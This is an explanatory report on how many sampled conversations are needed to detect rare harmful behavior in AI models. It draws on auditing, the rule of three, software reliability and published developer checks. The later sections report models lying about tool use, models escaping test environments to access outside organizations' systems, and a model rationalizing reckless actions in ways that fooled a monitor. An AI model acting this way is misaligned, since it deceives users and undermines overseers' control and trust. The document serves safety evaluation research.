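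When auditors use software to test every item, their work shifts to the items it flags, which can number in the hundreds. The auditor must find out whether these items point to misstatements or to weaknesses in the company's controls. The PCAOB does not prescribe how to do this, but in some cases the auditor may handle items with a common cause as a group. For example, a group might consist of invoices that differ from payments only because exchange rates moved.

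During the consultation, some respondents asked whether a run that flagged nothing would be sufficient evidence by itself. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary too much. It gave the example of an auditor who matches the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Both sets of records come from the company, so the auditor may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and payments. If the company passes these documents on electronically, it could have changed them, so auditors must evaluate how it received and handled them.

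Software that checks every record can therefore still miss errors. It finds only the discrepancies that someone programmed it to find, and someone else may have altered the records. Automated screening of AI transcripts has the same limits.

### Could AI developers weight conversations by severity?

Monetary unit sampling works because the auditor knows each item's recorded amount before inspecting it. That amount also limits the overstatement, since a $5,000 invoice cannot overstate the account by more than $5,000. AI conversations have no such figure, so a reviewer has to read an answer to learn how harmful it is, which takes the time that weighting the sample was meant to save. A developer would need a sign of severity that is visible in advance. Possible signs are the conversation's topic, the model's permissions, and whether anyone could reverse its actions.

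Topic is the easiest to apply to a chatbot, because the developer can sort prompts by subject before the candidate model answers them. In the invented case of the dangerous relationship advice, one conversation in 50,000 was harmful. Suppose 2% of conversations are about relationships, including all the harmful ones. Then one relationship conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer who reads 500 of them has a 39% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, compared with 1% for 500 drawn from all topics. But a user may ask for help finding an apartment and mention a frightening partner only in passing. If the developer has filed that conversation under housing, the extra reading of relationship conversations will miss it.

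A model's permissions are the closest match to a recorded amount. When a model uses software tools as an agent, the developer knows before the task begins whether the model can only read files or can also send messages, delete data or spend money. These permissions limit the damage the model can do directly, much as an item's recorded amount limits how much it can be overstated. The damage also depends on whether an action can be undone. A draft email is harmless until someone sends it, and a deleted file matters less if there is a backup.

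Suppose an agent completes a million tasks, and in 1% of them it can transfer money. The developer gives those tasks a weight of 100 and all the others a weight of 1, then selects 150 tasks in proportion to weight. In about 75 of the selected tasks, the agent can transfer money, compared with one or two in an ordinary random sample. Only about 75 tasks come from the other 99%, instead of about 148, so the developer is less likely to find a rare problem there. Statisticians use the same idea in importance sampling, where they draw some cases more often and correct for it in the result.

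Unlike an invoice amount, which is recorded in the books, the weight of 100 is a judgment. After a clean sample, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the overstatement is below $200,000. A developer could make a similar statement only about points on a scale it invented, and a weight of 10 or 1,000 would lead to a different conclusion from the same readings.

Some harms would get little or no weight on any of these measures. If the developer weights by permissions or reversibility, the conversation with the dangerous relationship advice would rank among the safest because the model had no tools and only wrote text, even though the death that might follow could not be reversed. Harm that builds up across many users, such as a slight tendency to flatter people or to favor one side of a political argument, would also get little weight. Small false invoices keep their combined weight in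 a monetary unit sample because dollars add up, but millions of flattering answers would still weigh very little together if the developer gave each one a weight near zero.

A model's omissions are like a company's unrecorded debts. If a model fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, the transcript may look ordinary, and an agent's summary of its work may leave out a file it deleted. As auditors do, developers can sample from another source. For agents, they can start from the bank's record of transfers or the server's record of deleted files and compare it with the agent's account of what it did. For advice, the other sources are complaints, incident reports and follow-up with users, which are available only after the model is in use.

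## How many samples would a rare, severe shift require?

The tolerable rate for advice that could get someone killed might be one conversation in a million. The auditors would then need to check about three million conversations and find no such advice in any of them, by the same arithmetic that underlies their samples of 60 and 150.

### The three-over-p rule

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is harmful, and a reviewer who recognizes every harmful case reads n outputs at random. The chance that all n are clean is $(1-p)^n$, as in the zero-failure plans above. The approver wants this chance to be no larger than some small number α when p equals the tolerable rate. Setting $(1-p)^n = \alpha$ and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

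$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and its logarithm is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the formula shrinks to

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson (1934). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the zero-failure case to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

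| Tolerable rate | Clean samples for 95% confidence | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours, or 12.5 working years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours, or 125 working years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,250 working years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 12,500 working years |

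In the invented relationship-advice case, where one conversation in 50,000 was harmful, a reviewer would have to read 150,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. At five minutes per conversation and 2,000 hours per working year, that would take a little over six years. Five minutes is a modest estimate, since the transcripts in the first dataset that Kutasov and colleagues tried would take about nine minutes each to read.

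Raising the confidence level adds relatively few samples. The 3 in the formula becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so moving from 95% to 99% increases the number of samples by about half. Lowering the tolerable rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the number by ten.

The same rule implies that n clean samples rule out harm rates above roughly 3/n. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate on requests of that kind is below 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough to rule out rates above 1 in 701.

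A small clean sample also provides much less information than a single failure. Suppose an approver wants to know whether a harm rate is 1 in 10,000 or half that. By Kaur's formulas, 520 clean answers reduce the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while one harmful answer among the 520 nearly doubles them.

A model's true harm rate must be far below the tolerable rate, p, for the model to pass such a test reliably. If its harm rate is half of p, a sample of 3/p outputs will contain at least one harmful case 78% of the time, and a zero-failure plan will then reject the model. Even a model with a harm rate one-tenth of p would fail 26% of the time.

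### Three clean samples for every future use

An approver may care more about how many people the model will hurt than about the rate of harm. If the model has N conversations and a share p of them is harmful, the expected number of harms is Np. Keeping this below one requires p to be below 1/N. Ruling out a rate of 1/N takes about 3N clean samples, so the developer would have to read about three times as many conversations as the model will ever have.

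In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user had only one conversation a week, reviewers would need to read 3.6 billion conversations without finding a harm to be 95% confident that the expected number of harms that week was below one. That reading would take 150,000 working years. The real volume is higher. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare behaviors will occur.

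Even if a developer settled for a weaker goal, checking three million conversations would take 125 working years, and finding no harm in any of them would still be compatible with nearly 1,200 harmful conversations a week at that scale.

### A finite batch of edits

A batch of proposed edits or training examples has an end, which changes the calculation. Suppose D edits in a batch of N are bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random. The chance of missing every bad one is the number of ways to draw n good edits divided by the number of ways to draw any n:

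$$P(\text{miss all}) = \binom{N-D}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If only one edit is bad, the chance of missing it equals the share of the batch that the reviewer leaves unread. A random check of 500 out of 10,000 edits finds the bad one 5% of the time, and the reviewer would have to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

| Bad edits among 10,000 | Chance that a check of 500 finds at least one | Edits to read for a 95% chance |
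|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 10% | 7,760 |
| 5 | 23% | 4,510 |
| 10 | 40% | 2,590 |
| 100 | 99% | 290 |

With 100 bad edits, the required sample is nearly the same size as the rule of three gives for a rate of 1 in 100. With ten, it is 2,590 instead of 2,995, because each good edit the reviewer sets aside makes the next one slightly more likely to be bad. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection meet some criterion, also notes that the ordinary zero-failure bound is conservative when the sample is drawn without replacement from a finite set.

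If only one edit is bad, random sampling has no advantage over reading from the top of the pile. At five minutes each, reading 9,500 edits takes about 790 hours, and reading the last 500 would add only 42 more. An approver who is worried about one bad edit should read them all or find a way to guess which to read first. One may well be enough to worry about, because a bad sentence in a model's written principles can affect every conversation to which it applies.

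### Detecting a change between two versions

Developers often want to know whether the candidate model is worse than the reference model, rather than whether its harm rate is below a fixed limit. Comparing the models takes far more samples, because chance affects both models' harm counts.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the harm rates of the reference and candidate models, with n outputs from each. The random error in an observed rate depends on the true rate, which complicates the algebra. Taking square roots avoids this because, for small rates, the square root of an observed rate has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ whatever the true rate is. The difference between the two square roots then has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$.

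A test at the 5% level declares a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time if the models are equally harmful. For the test to catch a real change 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2}{2(\sqrt{p_2}-\sqrt{p_1})^2} \approx \frac{4}{(\sqrt{p_2}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

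If retraining doubles a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 2.3 million outputs from each model to notice. The reference model's sample would contain 23 harmful outputs on average, and the candidate's 47. These counts typically vary by about five and seven by chance, so a gap of 23 or 24 would stand out most of the time, but not by a wide margin. Reading both samples at five minutes per output would take almost 200 working years.

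With 500 outputs from each model, there is a 98.5% chance that neither sample would contain a harmful output, in which case the two versions would look identical. A finding of "no significant difference" from a test that small is almost no evidence that the versions are equally safe.

Larger increases take fewer outputs to detect. By the same formula, detecting a tenfold increase from 1 in 100,000 takes roughly 90,000 outputs from each model, although the approximation is rough when the reference sample contains about one harmful output.

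For a more common harm, Kaur estimates that telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, close to the 4,663 this formula gives. AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect that difference only 23% of the time. Yet 299 clean answers are enough to show that a model's rate is below 1%, so a test set can be large enough to put an upper limit on that rate but much too small to compare two versions.

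Measuring a rate precisely requires even more samples. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million samples. A sample that size would contain about 100 harmful outputs on average, and a count of 100 has a random error of about ten.

### Why related samples count for less

All these figures assume independent samples, and a test set built from reworded scenarios or repeated answers to the same prompt breaks that assumption.

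The standard correction is the design effect. If each group contains m samples, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ, the correlation within a group, is 0 if the samples fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. Take the earlier example of 50 scenarios, each reworded ten times. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 10 and the 500 prompts are worth 50. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 91.

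Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal size. But the formula describes the precision of an estimated rate, and Kaur regards it as only a first approximation for rare harms. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group, is more accurate and discounts samples with no observed harms somewhat less. In the same example, their effective size is about half the nominal size, so ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about six million samples instead of three million.

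Published results don't always allow this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers collected five answers to each of 328 prompts, and according to the card, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Those cases are counted by prompt, so a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 scored answers was harmful. In one case, about half of the sampled answers were affected, which suggests a strong correlation within prompts. A similar problem arises when an expert spends a day trying to provoke harmful behavior from a model, building each attempt on the one before. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial because they are neither independent nor alike.

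It might seem to follow that a developer should collect one answer to each prompt and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. That is the best use of a fixed number of samples for estimating the harm rate across all conversations, but it can make individual prompts look safer than they are. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For most of these requests the chance of harm was small but not zero, and a single answer almost never revealed it. (The researchers also found a way to estimate such chances with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.)

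### Samples from the wrong situations

Even a very large, fully independent sample can reveal little about a severe harm if it comes from the wrong situations. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes models that misbehave only when a trigger is present, where the trigger is rare in tests but common in use. If the trigger appears in a share ε of the test inputs, an evaluator who draws inputs at random needs about 3/ε of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is the rule of three again, but ε is the trigger's rate in the test inputs, so the required sample size doesn't depend on how often the trigger appears in real use.

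One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather. If it snows on one test drive in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 drives to be reasonably sure of including at least one in snow. But a customer in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip.

A clean result therefore limits the harm rate only for inputs like the ones tested. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the harm rate in use, because harmful situations that are almost absent from the tests could make up almost all of the use. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another public test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, using two measures of text similarity. On both measures, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is partly by design, since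 the test prompts imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. The prompts may resemble real attacks quite well, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Even a perfect sample of real use gives an average that may describe few users. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that developers should state a model's reliability for particular users and conditions, because two people who run the same program can encounter its faults at very different rates. In the relationship-advice case, an extreme example, the harm rate for people planning to leave a violent partner was 40,000 times the average.

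### The argument that testing cannot prove very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Rules for civil aircraft called for critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not show that complex software met this standard.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

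The NASA researchers then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, they calculated how long testing would take to reveal the last bug that had to be fixed before the software met the standard. The results ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together once in several billion hours. But programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program received a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testers also can't check that failures are independent at the rates that matter. If joint failures occurred once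 in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably contain none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Both problems also apply to a panel of AI reviewers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking what a period without failures says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge, they derived the chance that a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t:

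$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Under the formula, a system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000. The chance of no failure is 95% only for a further period one nineteenth as long as the test. If a developer had read three million clean conversations, the formula would give a 95% chance that the next 158,000 would also be clean, which is about 80 seconds of use at 1.2 billion conversations a week.

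Littlewood and Strigini say that finding and fixing failures gives diminishing returns, because the most frequent failures appear first and each later fix removes a smaller part of the risk. In test data from one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also add a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it didn't.

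Language models are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies at once and produce three million answers quickly. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could work for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. But they added that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which may take longer than producing it. For AI, judging the answers is the harder step. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. By then, the main doubt was whether the test setup and the procedure for judging the results could be trusted. Similarly, an AI developer who gives three million transcripts to an automated reviewer can get through them all, but the reviewer's judgments may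 be unreliable.

In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini objected that some readers had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. If a machine can recognize a harm almost perfectly, an AI developer could extend the limit to much rarer failures.

### What prior evidence can save

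The calculations so far treat the sample as the only evidence. In a Bayesian analysis, the approver first assigns a probability to each possible harm rate, then updates those probabilities with the test results. An approver with good reason to trust a model before the test should need less testing.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) calculated how much road testing a self-driving car would need. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. If engineers were already 90% sure, before any road test, that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver, the requirement fell to 69 million miles. If they were only 10% sure, it rose to 476 million.

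The method deliberately makes the worst of what the engineers don't know. If they are sure to degree θ that the system is far better than required, the method places all the remaining doubt just above the tolerable rate p, where a test has most trouble finding a fault. Reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1, and each clean sample improves the odds by a factor of about $e^{p}$. The number of clean samples needed is then roughly

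$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

With θ at 90%, an approver would need to read 0.75/p clean conversations instead of 3/p. For a harm rate of one conversation in a million, that is about 750,000 conversations, which would take 31 working years instead of 125.

That reduces the reading, but not enough to make it practical, and the formula shows that a feasible sample adds little confidence. Suppose an approver reads 30,000 conversations, which takes 2,500 hours, and finds nothing wrong. To be 95% sure afterwards that the harm rate is below one in a million, the approver must have been 94.9% sure beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. An engineer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours must have thought the chance was almost exactly even before the test began.

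Prior evidence could also come from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues asked how much testing a new version of a car needs when the old one has completed its 69 million miles without a fatality. The new version needs none if the engineers are certain that it is no worse, 19 million miles if they are 99% sure, and 170 million if they are 80% sure. The last figure is higher than the old version's because an 80% chance of being no worse than a good car is weaker support than the original 90% confidence in the design. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that strong prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, but that each software version still needs some road testing.

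Blank and colleagues studied training pairs that looked harmless but made a model much more willing to give way to mistaken users. Their results suggest that an AI developer can't be 99% sure that retraining has made a model no worse.

### What the evidence would have to be for a model's values

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks and turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The equivalent record for a model's values would be a series of earlier candidate models that passed the same sign-off and then caused severe harm at less than the tolerable rate over many millions of conversations.

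That series would have to be long. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer who starts with no opinion of a development method, the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer would need eight successful models in a row to be 90% sure of the next one, and 18 to be 95% sure. To confirm each success, someone would have to have looked for the harm in actual use and been able to recognize it. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, and nobody has a good measure of that resemblance even for ordinary software.

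Evidence about how value shifts behave might do more to reduce the number of conversations developers must read. The worst-case method assumes that a bad model is only just bad enough to matter. If developers knew that value shifts almost always appear in at least one conversation in 1,000, about 3,000 clean conversations would be enough to show that such a shift was unlikely. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues believe that narrow training often has broad effects, which suggests that value shifts may tend to be widespread. To test this, researchers would have to produce many value shifts on purpose in models like the candidate and measure how widely each one spread. The invented relationship advice case would be an exception, because the model gives better advice than before in nearly every other conversation.

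Running a check on a model deliberately altered to have the harmful trait, as Kaur recommends, could also show how often the check detects it. If the check flags the altered model nine times in ten and a sound model only one time in ten, a few clean runs on the candidate are strong evidence. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The altered model must also hide the trait about as well as a real shift would, which is hard to guarantee for a shift nobody has seen yet.

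A mathematical proof would be the strongest prior evidence, but proofs apply to a formal description of a system. Engineers can write such a description for a braking rule, but nobody has written one for good judgment about when a frightened person should confide in a partner.

The strongest evidence available now may concern the safeguards around the model. Zhao and colleagues place much of their hope in simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands and left the rest of the protection to separate mechanisms. An AI agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever its values, and a developer can confirm the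 lack of access without reading transcripts. No comparable barrier exists for harmful advice, which reaches the user as ordinary text.

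## What have AI developers' sampled checks caught and missed?

A person would need 125 working years to read three million conversations, so developers who want very large samples use AI models to read them. In June 2026, OpenAI described a check for new models that it had tried on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Three months later, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million transcripts for security incidents. Both checks found real problems, and both companies have described what their checks missed.

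### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the reference model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
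2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades every reply for each listed kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies serves as a forecast of how often the candidate will misbehave after release.
5. After release, the developer grades a sample of real replies in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

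Because the prompts come from real users, they resemble ordinary use much more closely than a tester's prompts do, and the candidate model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests.

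OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT use still excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The simulation would not show, for example, that a candidate model misreads the medical reports people upload. The candidate also writes only one reply per conversation, so the method could miss a harm that builds up over many replies. In early experiments, however, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

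### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tested the method on successive GPT-5 models, tracking 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. In April, before anyone on the team had seen the real rates, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation.

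According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 bad replies in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15.

OpenAI's older check uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It can be compared directly with the simulation in nine categories of forbidden content. Across three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation forecast the right direction 12 times and the older check 7 times. The simulation's one mistake was to forecast a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.2, when the rate rose by two-thirds. On the 14 occasions when the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times, little better than chance.

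The results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
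| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and an approver could have acted on that warning before release. But the simulation's three largest errors, in the last three rows, were all underestimates, the kind that leads to false acceptance.

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. GPT-5.2's rate would have been a closer estimate, off by a factor of about three.

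A larger sample would not have fixed that forecast. It came from about 200,000 conversations, which would have contained about 70 cases at the true rate. The simulation produced about three, a gap too wide to be chance. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release and compared the results with its real behavior. They concluded that most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. They suspect a difference in the software used to generate replies, which they have since corrected. A perfect reproduction would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

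Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer to the real rate in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited help to an approver, because nobody knows at sign-off which rates are about to change.

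The real rates also changed after release. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. An approver who compares a candidate with one week of the reference model's traffic could therefore mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of retraining.

### How rare a failure could the simulation find?

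Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. They calculated the audit's detection limit for new kinds of misbehavior, meaning the lowest rate that the audit would reveal with a stated probability. New kinds are harder to find than listed ones because the auditor does not know what to look for.

They assumed that the auditor would notice any new misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any that was above the limit. Sharing the 5% equally gives each kind a 0.5% chance of going unnoticed. The detection limit is the lowest rate θ at which

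$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{N}{k}\,\theta^k (1-\theta)^{N-k} \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

The left side is the probability that a sample of N conversations contains at most nine cases. It falls to 0.5% when the expected number of cases, Nθ, is about 20. With 700,000 conversations, θ is then about 20 in 700,000, or 1 in 35,000.

The rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 233,000 for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten cases instead of one, which raises the expected number of cases needed from 3 to 15.7. Splitting the 5% among ten possible behaviors raises it further, to 20.

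Requiring ten cases is sensible, since an auditor could easily overlook one odd reply among 700,000, but it is an assumption that ten are enough. The main evidence is that the automated audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. OpenAI knows of no other significant new misbehavior in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The researchers call the evidence limited because calculator hacking was fairly common.

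The limit is higher before a release. The simulation of GPT-5.4 used about 200,000 conversations, which gives a limit of about 1 in 10,000 under the same assumptions. In the invented relationship-advice case, where one conversation in 50,000 was harmful, a simulation of that size would contain about four harmful replies and have less than a 1% chance of containing at least ten. An audit of 700,000 real conversations would have an 89% chance of containing at least ten, but by then the dangerous advice would already have reached users. The auditor would also have to recognize the advice as dangerous, and none of OpenAI's 20 categories describes it.

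OpenAI also gives a separate floor of 1 in 200,000 messages, below which it does not expect the method to measure how often a behavior occurs. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, but would contain none 37% of the time. Finding no cases in a simulation of that size therefore does not show that the true rate is below the floor.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation each, the failure would happen about 120 times a week. OpenAI says that developers still need tests aimed directly at failures this rare.

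### Checks by outsiders, and checks of agents

Only OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behavior that occurs once in about 33,000 replies.

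The old WildChat conversations were still useful for forecasting. In the main study, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking, OpenAI's one new misbehavior, on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in real use, so an outside evaluator could have found it without access to private data.

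WildChat was much less useful for predicting how agents behave. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they used contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Even OpenAI can't simply replay an agent's work, because the files and websites it used may have changed. Giving an unapproved model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge model could tell the imitation from the real session 88% of the time. The judge did no better than chance after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records of earlier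 tool responses.

### Anthropic's search for security incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events two days later. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network.

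Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In these runs, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the unauthorized access.

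*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that the search missed a fourth incident. To work quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search its records, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The runs included the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

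The July review was meant to cover every relevant run, so sampling error should not have been a problem. But it missed some runs because they were not on the list used for the review, and Anthropic found them only when it had to assemble its records for someone else.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

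Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. These four may also have been easier to find than any that remain, since Anthropic had already found them once. The first scan looked for internet access, so the result is little evidence about harms that do not require it.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how an automated reader can fail. The company ran an existing monitor, a different system from the one used in the search, on the transcript of the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Throughout the transcript, the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged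 about half.

Human readers had trouble with the same reasoning. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 usually continued even with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Reviewers can therefore misjudge how serious an incident is even when they have the right transcript.

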